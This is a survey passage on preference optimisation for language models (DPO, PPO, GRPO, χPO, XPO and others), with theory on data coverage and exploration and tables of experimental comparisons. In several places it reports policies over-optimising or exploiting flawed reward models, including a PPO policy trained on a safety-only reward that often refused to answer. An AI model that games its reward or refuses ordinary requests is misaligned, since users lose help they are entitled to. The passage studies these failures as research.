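QRPO (quantile reward policy optimisation) works with single responses. It replaces the reward with a quantile $u$, the share of the reference policy's own responses to the prompt that score no higher. If there are no ties, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, and the partition function, intractable in general, becomes $Z = \beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$. The loss can then compare $\beta\,\ell_\theta(y)$ directly with $u - \beta\log Z$. Because a quantile is a rank, the size of the differences between rewards is lost again in this basic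 form. KTO can use a program's verdicts directly as its good and bad labels, but these set only the direction in which each response's probability should move, not a target for it.

Several objectives at once raise a similar problem. PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that Shi and colleagues used, records separately which response is better and which is safer. Where the two verdicts conflict, ordinary DPO needs one winner, and whoever picks it fixes the trade-off before training begins. Multi-objective DPO, which Zhanhui Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, makes the trade-off adjustable. For a combined reward $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$, it trains on verdicts about the first objective and corrects for the second:

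$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_w)-\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_l) - w_2\big[r_2(x,y_w)-r_2(x,y_l)\big]}{w_1}\right)$$

The correction requires an explicit reward model for the second objective, and each choice of weights needs its own training run.

A hard constraint, such as a limit on the share of unsafe responses, is harder to handle with DPO. The standard approach subtracts λ times a safety penalty from the reward and adjusts λ until the policy just meets the limit. For any given λ, the optimal policy has the usual form, so a DPO policy could represent it. But finding the right λ requires checking how often the current policy's responses are unsafe, which can't be determined from a fixed set of preference pairs. Full RLHF already generates those responses during training.

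Direct losses can express most of what an explicit reward can, provided they have access to one. But needing reward scores removes part of DPO's original appeal, since someone has to supply them.

### Cyclic preferences

Neither an explicit reward nor a better loss helps with circular preferences, which can arise even if every individual is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Swamy and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model for most of their analysis, but they say that it is not a reasonable assumption for data pooled across raters, and that pooling is unavoidable at scale.

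Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 60% of the time. If all three comparisons are equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A a reward of 0.42, C a reward of 0 and B a reward of −0.42. With a small β, full RLHF and DPO both learn to produce A almost every time, although most people prefer C to A. IPO does no better, because it scores each response by its average win rate against a fixed set of responses, and A has the highest average against an even mixture of the three.

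The main alternative treats alignment as a game between two policies, which a policy wins when people prefer its response. Munos and colleagues' *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) looks for the Nash equilibrium of this game, a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy in the example answers C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth of the time each. Swamy and colleagues' *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) seeks the same solution through self-play, rewarding each response by how often it beats other responses from the same policy.

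These methods need a model that judges pairs of responses rather than scores single ones. They also need fresh responses, because the opponent changes as the policy does. They do not need a policy-gradient loss. Calandriello and colleagues showed in 2024 that the IPO loss leads to the Nash equilibrium if both responses in each pair come from the current policy and a preference model judges between them.

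## Theory with limited data: coverage, sample size and exploration

A preference dataset samples only a tiny part of what a language model could write, so many policies fit it equally well. It therefore matters which of them a training run reaches and how bad that policy might be.

### A response that nobody judged

In Theorem 4.1 of *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) state that every policy full RLHF can reach from a given dataset also minimises the DPO loss on that dataset, but that full RLHF cannot reach some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss.

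The first half follows from the algebra behind DPO, since an optimal RLHF policy fits the preference judgements exactly as well as the reward model it was trained on. If that policy exploits a flaw in the reward model, it is therefore also a solution for DPO.

The other half rests on an example with three responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The dataset is a single comparison, in which the first response beats the second. If the trained policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

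$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$$

which reaches its minimum as soon as $b = 0$, whatever $a$ is. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore fits perfectly, although it puts 90% of its probability on a response that nobody judged. Full RLHF cannot produce this policy, because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by a factor, and any multiple of zero is zero.

This example depends mostly on the third response having a reference probability of zero. Real language models give every sequence of tokens some probability, however small. If the reference probabilities were 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 instead, full RLHF could also reach (0.1, 0, 0.9), provided the reward model scored the third response 6.1β above the first. The data do not rule this out, and with β = 0.1 it is an error of only 0.61 on the Bradley–Terry scale. With unrestricted networks and no zeros, the two sets of solutions are the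 same, as Swamy and colleagues' theorem implies.

But the methods still treat the third response differently. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) has a KL divergence of about 3.9 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) from the reference, against 0.70 for always giving the chosen response. Full RLHF computes this penalty on its own samples, so the penalty grows as the policy starts to produce the third response, and only a higher score can offset it. If the reward model scores the first and third responses equally, the RLHF optimum gives the first 98%. The offline DPO loss is the same for all these policies, so the network and the optimiser determine which one training produces.

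Xu and colleagues also ran a toy experiment with eight prompts, eight responses and preference data that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored uncovered responses too highly, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probability low. So the problem can arise without any zeros, though one small simulation isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

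### How much the data must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this intuition into conditions on coverage, meaning how much of the space of possible responses the data sample. They assume that the pairs come from the reference policy. Global coverage requires a constant $C$ such that, for every policy π,

$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

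Because a policy could give the rarest response every time, $C$ must be at least one divided by that response's probability under the reference policy. If the reference policy writes a response one time in a million, $C$ must be at least a million, and most long responses are far rarer than that. Local coverage requires the same bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

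Let ε be the mean squared error of the learned reward, explicit or implicit, on responses from the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that DPO falls short of the optimal policy by at most an amount of order $C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For full RLHF the bound is of order $C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, provided that the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$. The relevant KL radius is then $2R'/\beta$. This follows because the reference policy has zero KL penalty, so a policy that beats it on the penalised objective can't have a penalty larger than its gain in predicted reward, which is at most $2R'$.

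They also prove that DPO needs global coverage. Without it, a policy can have accurate implicit rewards on the reference policy's responses and still have a value of minus infinity. This is a stricter test than the one Xu and colleagues used, because their example involves a unanimous preference that no bounded reward could guarantee. But the proof again uses three responses, and the loss is infinite because one of them has zero probability under the reference policy.

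A finite version of the failure can still occur. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of about 0.5, 0.5 and one in a million, all three have a true reward of 0, and β = 0.1. The reference policy is then already optimal. A policy whose implicit rewards are 0.1 too low on both common responses gives each of them 37% of its reference probability, which leaves 63% for the rare one. Its mean squared error is only 0.01, and comparisons between the two common responses can't detect the errors because they cancel. Only about one pair in 500,000 would include the rare response. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 8 nats, which reduces its regularised value by 0.8, and the loss is larger if the rare response is worse than the others.

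Full RLHF would make the same mistake if its reward model overrated the rare response by about 1.4. An error that large is possible if the model's scores range from −1 to 1, but not if they range from −0.5 to 0.5. With the wider range, the theorem's KL radius is 20 nats, which is a loose constraint. The guarantee for full RLHF therefore holds when β is small, but it is weak. Song and colleagues themselves point out that a bounded KL divergence still allows exponentially large probability ratios.

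The separation also depends on assuming that the explicit reward is bounded and the implicit one is not. They defend this assumption on practical grounds, because developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores but have no equally natural way to limit a policy's log ratios. DPO would have the same guarantee as full RLHF if one could discard every policy outside the KL radius before running it.

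Their method HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation) approximates this by adding a KL penalty to the DPO loss and computing it on fresh, unlabelled samples. It still needs no reward model. In a summarisation test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% according to GPT-4, against 44.4% for DPO, and a KL divergence of 49, against 69. It still scored below published PPO results, so DPO probably has other weaknesses besides the missing KL penalty.

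Moving probability to unseen responses can help, however, because networks generalise and the best response may well be missing from the data. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), where the data compare only the first two. The example as printed gives the unseen third response the lowest reward, but swapping the two reward weights produces the behaviour they describe. The rewards are then 1, 5.5 and 10, and a linear model that learns the difference between the first two correctly predicts a still higher reward for the third. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the third response rises from 33% to 99%, and the second, which judges usually chose, falls to about 1%.

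In this example, the data miss a response but cover both features, which is enough. In a simulation with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO still moved probability to the half that the data did not cover, although the data gave no reason to do so. Data for language models cannot realistically cover individual responses, so much depends on whether the network's internal features generalise correctly to new ones, which the coverage theorems do not establish.

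### A stronger penalty than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for both DPO and PPO. Suppose a policy always gives a response that the reference model gives one time in a million. The probability ratio is a million, but the KL divergence is only 13.8 nats. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 1.38, so a reward model that overrates the response by 1.4 is enough to outweigh it. An error of this size would be unsurprising, because the data contain almost no evidence about such a rare response.

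They propose penalising the average ratio itself,

$$\mathcal{C}^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

which is the chi-squared divergence up to a shift and a scale. This quantity also bounds how much a reward model's error can grow between the reference policy's responses and those of π. Penalising it is a form of pessimism, the principle in reinforcement learning of trusting a high estimate only as far as the data support it.

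The resulting method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses $\log z$, with $z$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, χPO uses $z + \log z$ and clips the resulting margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\text{clip}\big[\beta(z_w + \log z_w) - \beta(z_l + \log z_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The extra term penalises large ratios heavily. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a response's probability can grow by a factor of up to about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, under the KL penalty alone, but only by a factor of roughly 11 under the mixed penalty.

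An example from the paper, with numbers filled in, shows that the effect doesn't require any probability to be zero. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 pairs. The reference policy produces one decent response half the time and two others with a probability of 1 in 2,000 each. The learner knows that one of the rare responses is excellent and the other worthless, but not which is which. There is about a 14% chance that neither appears in the data, and the learner may then pick the worthless one.

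| | Decent | Rare, excellent | Rare, worthless | Common, worthless | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Learned reward | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.499 | 0.25 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.957 | 0.000 | 0.02 |
| DPO, β = 0.15 | 0.940 | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.47 |
| χPO, β = 0.05 | 0.994 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.50 |

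With β = 0.05, DPO ends up far worse than the policy it started from. It also makes every response in the data less likely, including the decent one, a case of likelihood displacement. Full RLHF with the same learned reward and the same β would arrive at the same policy. A larger β repairs most of the damage in this example, but Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate one in which no value of β does. They also show that adding an imitation term to the DPO loss, a remedy several groups had proposed, does not solve the problem.

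Their main theorem covers any comparison policy $\pi^\star$. With $n$ pairs and a suitable β, χPO falls short of that policy's reward by at most an amount of order

$$e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^\star}\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $R$ is the range of the rewards and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the class. (A further factor for the range of the implicit rewards is left out.) Only the comparison policy needs good coverage, whereas the corresponding guarantees for DPO require it of every policy in the class. χPO won't find an excellent response that the data miss, but it should do about as well as the best policy that the data do cover.

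However, the ideal β depends on the coverage of a policy nobody knows in advance, and the policy class must contain the optimum under the new penalty. The result also needs the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that for general preferences, including cyclic ones, coverage of a single policy is not enough for any method.

### How many comparisons each method needs

Even with good coverage, DPO may need more data than a reward model, because its policy has to encode a value function and a reward model does not. Shi and colleagues build a task in which this difference measurably hurts DPO.

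Each response consists of two tokens, and $d$ features describe the first. The first token's direct contribution to the reward depends on only $k$ of these features, but it also affects the expected reward from the second token through all $d$. A reward model therefore has to find $k$ non-zero weights for the first token, whereas a DPO policy has to estimate $d$ weights. The analysis assumes both methods have the correct weights for the second token.

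With $n$ comparisons, the DPO policy's error is at least of order $d/n$, while the reward model's error is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. If we ignore constants and take $d$ = 10,000, $k$ = 10 and $n$ = 100,000, these bounds are 0.1 for the DPO policy and 0.03 for the reward model.

The error in this theorem is the mean squared error of the reward differences on the training pairs, which does not measure how good the final policy is. Shi and colleagues bound the final policy's loss of value in a companion theorem. The loss is at most of order $(k\log d/n)^{1/4}$ for full RLHF and at least of order $d/n$ for DPO, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the geometry of the data. The table ignores those factors and the constants.

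| Comparisons | DPO, reward error or lost value, at least | Reward model, reward error, at most | Full RLHF, lost value, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.096 | 0.31 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.0096 | 0.098 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0030 | 0.055 |

The guaranteed gap in reward error disappears at about 1.1 million comparisons, because $d/n$ shrinks faster than a square root does. The guaranteed gap in the final policy's value disappears sooner, by about 48,000. Beyond those points the theorems no longer establish which method is ahead, so DPO may still be behind.

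The bound for DPO is a worst case over possible rewards, and the bound for the reward model requires an estimator with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Reward models fitted by ordinary maximum likelihood, the usual method, have no such advantage in this analysis. The separation also depends on the token-by-token structure. If a single feature vector describes the whole response and both models are linear in it, the two methods need the same amount of data.

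Shi and colleagues found the predicted pattern in GPT-2 Large. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the reward model outperformed the policy as the data shrank. They didn't use a sparsity penalty, which would have connected the experiment to the theorem, so the result supports the general idea that rewards are easier to learn than policies more than it supports the theorem's specific rates.

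### Finding responses the model rarely writes

Collecting new comparisons during training should help with coverage, but only if the new responses differ from the old ones. Suppose β = 0.05 and one response has a reward 1 higher than all the others, but the reference policy generates it one time in a million. The optimal policy would generate it 99.8% of the time. Online DPO, which samples both responses in each pair from the current policy, would need about 500,000 pairs on average before it appeared once, if nothing else in training made it more likely.

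*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. For any β below about 0.087, there is a problem with only two responses in which online DPO has a constant probability of staying at least 1/8 below the optimal value for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. This is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05, 134,000 at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. The obstacle is serious for very small β and mild or absent at β = 0.1. It is not specific to DPO, since PPO also samples from its current policy.

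Their method, XPO, adds an exploration bonus to online DPO. In each round it draws one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy, and it then minimises

$$-\sum_{i}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_w^{(i)}) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(y_l^{(i)})\big) \;+\; \alpha\sum_i \log\pi_\theta(\tilde y^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})$$

over all pairs so far. The new term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy already writes, which pushes the policy towards less familiar ones.

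This also has a more principled interpretation. For the optimal policy, the implicit reward of a response is its true reward minus the best achievable value for the prompt. Assigning low implicit rewards to familiar responses therefore means assuming that something better exists. If it does, the policy may find it, and if it doesn't, the next comparisons will correct the assumption. Reinforcement learning researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. It is the opposite of the pessimism in χPO, which suits offline learning because an offline learner can't correct an optimistic error, whereas an online learner can do so with a few more comparisons.

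Xie and colleagues prove that XPO comes within ε of the optimal value after a number of comparisons proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the range of the rewards. The coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures coverage under the best possible data distribution, so a poor reference policy does not inflate it. In the two-response problem it is at most 2. For language models it could be very large, unless the policies in the class resemble one another.

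The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss in every round. The bonus moves some of the difficulty from sampling to optimisation, because it makes the loss non-convex even for simple linear policies. The authors expect the loss to become harder to minimise as β shrinks, which is when exploration matters most.

The language-model experiment with XPO is inconclusive. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, XPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3% for the same procedure without the exploration bonus. According to the paper, a different random seed can change such results by three or four points.

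Later work questions whether optimism or pessimism is needed. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that fits a reward or preference model to the comparisons so far and adopts the policy that is optimal for it. The paper shows that the learner's total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only as $\log T$. In the offline setting, the learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons, with coverage of just one policy. The paper argues that the KL penalty already provides the exploration. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an optimal policy can change a response's probability under the reference policy by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so the learner always has some chance of trying any response that the reference policy would write.

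However, the same factor multiplies their online bound. It is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, 500 million at β = 0.05 and $10^{43}$ at β = 0.01. The results are compatible because Wu and colleagues hold β fixed and study how the shortfall grows with time, while Xie and colleagues study what happens as β becomes small. Greedy sampling has a good guarantee when the policy is meant to stay near the reference, but the case for deliberate exploration is strongest when the aim is to find responses that the starting model would almost never write.

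## Direct comparisons of DPO and PPO

The theorems favour one method or the other under conditions that are hard to check in a real model. A more direct test is to train the same model both ways and compare the results. The first such experiments reached opposite conclusions, partly because the two methods did not always receive the same information.

### The DPO paper's comparison

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three tasks. In the most controlled one, GPT-2 Large had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and also labelled the preference pairs. The researchers varied the strength of the KL penalty in 22 training runs covering all the methods tested, and plotted the average true reward against the KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO got more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO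 trained on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model's.

This result is more informative about PPO than about DPO. PPO was using those scores to maximise an objective whose optimum, by definition, has the highest reward available at a given KL divergence. If DPO found a policy with higher reward at the same KL divergence, PPO must have stopped short of that optimum. The experiment is good evidence that PPO was hard to run well in 2023, but it doesn't show that a properly optimised RLHF policy would be worse than DPO's.

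The second task was to summarise Reddit posts with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones and chose DPO's 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). PPO's summaries got much worse at high temperatures. On news articles, which neither model was trained on, the win rates at temperature 0 were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

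In a direct comparison, human judges preferred DPO to PPO 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO 54% of the time when also asked which summary was more concise, and 47% when asked only which was better. This seven-point difference due to wording is larger than the four-point lead on Reddit posts.

For dialogue, the third task, they did not train their own PPO model. They tried a published one but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat a base model without fine-tuning. As a rough proxy for PPO, they instead generated 128 responses and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this proxy or better, which is at best indirect evidence of how it compares with PPO.

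### Dialogue and safety after more work on PPO

Xu and colleagues tuned PPO more carefully and found that it outperformed DPO. Their dialogue experiment used Llama 2 7B and HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons of an assistant's replies. GPT-4 chose PPO's response for 42% of prompts and DPO's for 30%, and judged the other 28% ties. Human judges chose PPO's response for 45% and DPO's for 29%. In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues still cited the GPT-4 figures as evidence against DPO.

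The figures are weaker evidence than their long use suggests. GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts, and if the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in five. Against the responses that people had chosen in the dataset, the methods performed almost equally, with PPO winning 57% and losing 22%, and DPO winning 55% and losing 24%. A reward model that neither method had trained on gave PPO a clearer lead of 0.718 to 0.611, with 0.532 for the SFT model. But raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 removed most of this lead, lowering PPO's score to 0.629 and DPO's to 0.597.

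For the safety experiment, Xu and colleagues merged the separate helpfulness and safety verdicts in PKU-SafeRLHF into one, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and otherwise the safer one. In their main results for Llama 2 7B, PPO has a helpfulness score of +1.69 and gives safe responses 99.5% of the time, compared with −2.86 and 95.8% for DPO. The helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model from the dataset's creators.

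These two results come from different training data. PPO trained on all the pairs, while DPO trained only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. An appendix contains the missing runs:

| Training pairs | PPO, helpfulness | PPO, safe responses | DPO, helpfulness | DPO, safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +1.69 | 99.5% | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | +5.88 | 92.6% | +2.46 | 80.8% |
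| Only pairs of one safe and one unsafe response | −8.04 | 94.9% | −2.86 | 95.8% |

PPO is well ahead in the first two rows. The DPO runs started from a model with extra SFT on safe responses. PPO reached +4.47 and 99.6% when it started from the same model, so its lead on the full data did not come from a better starting point.

DPO does better in the last row. Pairs of one safe and one unsafe response contain information about safety but hardly any about helpfulness, so the reward model learned to score only safety, and the PPO policy often refused to answer. DPO trained on the same pairs lost much less helpfulness. PPO seems to have optimised the reward further in each case, which improved results when the reward was good but made them worse when it was flawed.

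### Code generation

The widest gaps appeared in programming. Xu and colleagues trained three sizes of Code Llama on APPS, a collection of programming problems with automatic test cases. They measured how often at least one of five generated programs was correct. They had no preference pairs for these problems, so they compared PPO with an iterative form of DPO.

| Model size | SFT, introductory / competition | Iterative DPO | PPO |
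|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0% / 2.8% | 20.9% / 1.3% | 29.4% / 2.4% |
| 13B | 33.7% / 3.6% | 33.0% / 2.8% | 36.4% / 4.6% |
| 34B | 38.6% / 3.9% | 34.2% / 3.7% | 44.4% / 9.1% |

PPO beat DPO at every model size. At 7B it did no better than the SFT model it started from, but its gains grew as the models got larger.

CodeContests contains harder problems from programming competitions. Each model generated 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that passed the public tests. The 34B model solved 22.4% of the test problems after PPO, compared with 15.2% after SFT alone, 3.2% after iterative DPO and 0% after ordinary DPO. AlphaCode, a specialised system with 41 billion parameters, solved 16.4%, which was also below the PPO result.

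PPO and DPO received different training signals. In PPO, the model generated its own programs and received a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. This required no reward model and left little to exploit. On CodeContests, ordinary DPO used correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, none of them written by the model. On APPS, iterative DPO sampled five programs per problem from the model, but when all five failed, a correct solution from the dataset became the chosen response, paired with one of the model's failed programs. The policy can lower its loss on such a pair by learning to distinguish the dataset's style from its own, without learning anything about correctness.

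PPO also trained for up to 16 epochs (passes through the data), and Xu and colleagues kept the version that did best on validation problems. They stopped DPO after one epoch because its performance had already deteriorated. The model that scored 0% had begun to write meaningless fragments of code. This result shows that DPO on such data can ruin a working model, but not how far PPO would lead a DPO run that had not collapsed.

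However, a DPO variant did better than PPO on logic questions in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning by Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing* (2024). Both methods trained a Llama 2 7B model on its own solutions, with the same rewards for intermediate steps as well as final answers. The paper suggests that noise in the step rewards made it harder for PPO to train its value network. PPO's advantage in code may therefore have come partly from the perfect feedback that test cases provide.

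### The algorithm's effect next to the data's

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two methods using the same labelled data. They started from the 13-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 2 and used five preference datasets, each capped at 60,908 pairs. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs they used for DPO, and ran PPO on the same prompts. They averaged the results over eleven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

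| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO outscored DPO with all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered far more. Moving from the worst dataset to the best raised the average score by 6.3 points with either method, and DPO trained on UltraFeedback beat PPO trained on any of the other four. Over a wider set of 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, with the low end well below the SFT model's 56.8.

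Ivison and colleagues report that PPO's largest average gains over DPO were in coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), while it lost 2.5 points in truthfulness. The differences varied considerably between datasets. The safety gain comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, which made both models less safe, but the DPO model much more so (67.3 against 79.4 for PPO). On the other four datasets together, DPO was marginally safer. Most of the reasoning gain comes from Nectar, where PPO also lost 8 points in truthfulness. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO-trained models were more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain part of the pattern.

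In full RLHF, developers can also improve the reward model and the prompts. When used to pick the best of 16 responses, a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the average score over the SFT model by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the 13-billion-parameter one. Yet using the larger reward model in PPO raised the final average only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 53% to 58%. Adding unlabelled mathematics and coding prompts lowered the average by about 0.4 points. However, when PPO used the large reward model and only GSM8K's training prompts, GSM8K accuracy reached 62%, up from 46% before preference training.

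A check with Llama 3 8B gave similar results. DPO scored 64.1, while PPO scored 64.9 with a reward model of the same size and 65.8 with the 70B one. With the added prompts, the same set-up scored 58.9, so a poor choice of prompts lowered PPO's score by much more than its lead over DPO. For general chat models in 2024, PPO's advantage seems real but small.

### Does the reward model know more than the pairs?

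Work since 2025 has made it clearer that the result depends on where the reward comes from. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) ran an unusually clean test, which treated the scores of one large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the ground truth and measured how highly each method's responses scored. For each of 120,000 real user prompts, it sampled responses from Llama 3 SFT models and paired the highest-scoring response with a random one. It then used these pairs to train models with DPO, SimPO and KTO.

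The reinforcement learning runs used RLOO, a method related to GRPO in which a response's advantage is its score minus the average score of the other responses to that prompt. The scores came either from the judge itself or from a new reward model fitted to the pairs. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the judge scored the trained model above the SFT model.

| Method | Source of the reward | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
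|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs labelled by the judge | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| SimPO | Pairs labelled by the judge | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| KTO | Pairs labelled by the judge | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| RLOO | The judge itself | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| RLOO | Reward model fitted to the pairs | 57.3% | 52.6% |

With access to the judge, RLOO beat DPO at 8B but not at 70B. Another online method, the researchers' own, beat DPO at both sizes, with 78.6% and 85.7%. With only the information in the pairs, the reinforcement learning methods barely improved on the SFT model. They over-optimised the fitted reward model, whose scores kept rising during training while the judge's fell.

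This conflicts with the results of Ivison and colleagues, whose PPO models also depended on reward models fitted to the pairs but still performed slightly better than DPO. The newer experiment gave DPO an advantage because its pairs came from the model being trained and because the researchers did not look for the best way to fit a reward model, which they considered outside the paper's scope. The 70B figures also come from single runs. Even so, the experiment shows that full RLHF can perform much worse than DPO when both start from the same judgements and the reward model is mediocre.

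Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, took the opposite approach and gave every method the same strong reward model. They mainly wanted to test whether writing out a line of thought before answering helps in ordinary conversation, as it does in mathematics. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with DPO, PPO and GRPO on about 7,500 chat prompts. For DPO, the starting model wrote eight responses to each prompt before training, and the reward model's scores determined the pairs. The figures are averages over seven benchmarks for the models that wrote out their thoughts.

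| Starting model | Before preference training | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B with SFT | 31.2 | 36.3 | 39.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with SFT | 33.0 | 37.4 | 39.3 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT | 37.8 | 43.0 | 48.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT | 34.1 | 37.9 | 42.2 | 43.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without SFT | 1.4 | 4.3 | 25.6 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B without SFT | 10.6 | 22.9 | 10.0 | 36.4 |

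GRPO led DPO by about 5 points on average in the four cases with SFT, and the gap was about the same for models that answered without thinking first. Without SFT, DPO improved Qwen but hardly improved Llama, PPO did not improve Qwen, and GRPO improved both models. A comparison of only DPO and PPO would therefore have favoured PPO on Llama and DPO on Qwen.

The 5-point lead comes almost entirely from four benchmarks on which an AI judge rates chat or creative writing. On the other three, which test factual knowledge and the ability to follow precise instructions, the four DPO models average 38.5 and the four GRPO models 38.3. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested simple instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. The Llama model followed 56.0% of these after SFT, 45.1% after DPO, 43.4% after PPO and 36.4% after GRPO. GRPO came last in six of the eight comparisons that started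 from SFT models. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model, which has trouble telling whether a response has followed such an instruction. As in the safety experiment, the method that raised the reward most also lost the most on a quality the reward did not capture.

Replacing the reward model had a bigger effect than replacing the algorithm. With ArmoRM, an older and weaker reward model, the Llama model's average score after GRPO fell from 42.1 to 30.2, below the SFT model it started from and 6 points below DPO with the better reward model. Ivison and colleagues had found that a larger reward model made little difference, so their ranking of factors by importance probably does not hold for every choice of models and benchmarks.

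### Smaller reports from 2026

Whether reinforcement learning helps may depend on model size. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a variant of GRPO scored slightly below the best offline methods on GSM8K with a model of 0.5 billion parameters. With 1.5 billion parameters it reached 58.0%, against 54.4% for SFT, the largest gain of any method at that size. The paper attributes this to the larger model solving enough problems for its own correct solutions to be useful training data. This would also fit the results on APPS, where PPO helped the larger Code Llama models but not the smallest.

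*StatLLaMA* (2026) describes a language model for statistics whose developers first tried GRPO. They found it very sensitive to its settings and to the mix of training data, and it often improved one ability at the expense of another. They then switched to DPO, which improved general reasoning while the model kept its specialised knowledge. The paper reports on one project and is not a controlled comparison.

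In *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026), GRPO scored 0.0021 higher than a combination of imitation and DPO on an internal benchmark. The researchers caution that this comparison does not isolate the effect of the preference loss, and they had not yet repeated the runs with different random seeds. The rest of the system could also change the outcome, since GRPO raised another model's score from 0.281 to 0.297 but lowered it from 0.284 to 0.278 when the system included a lightweight ranker. The small difference between GRPO and the combination is therefore not a reason to prefer either method.

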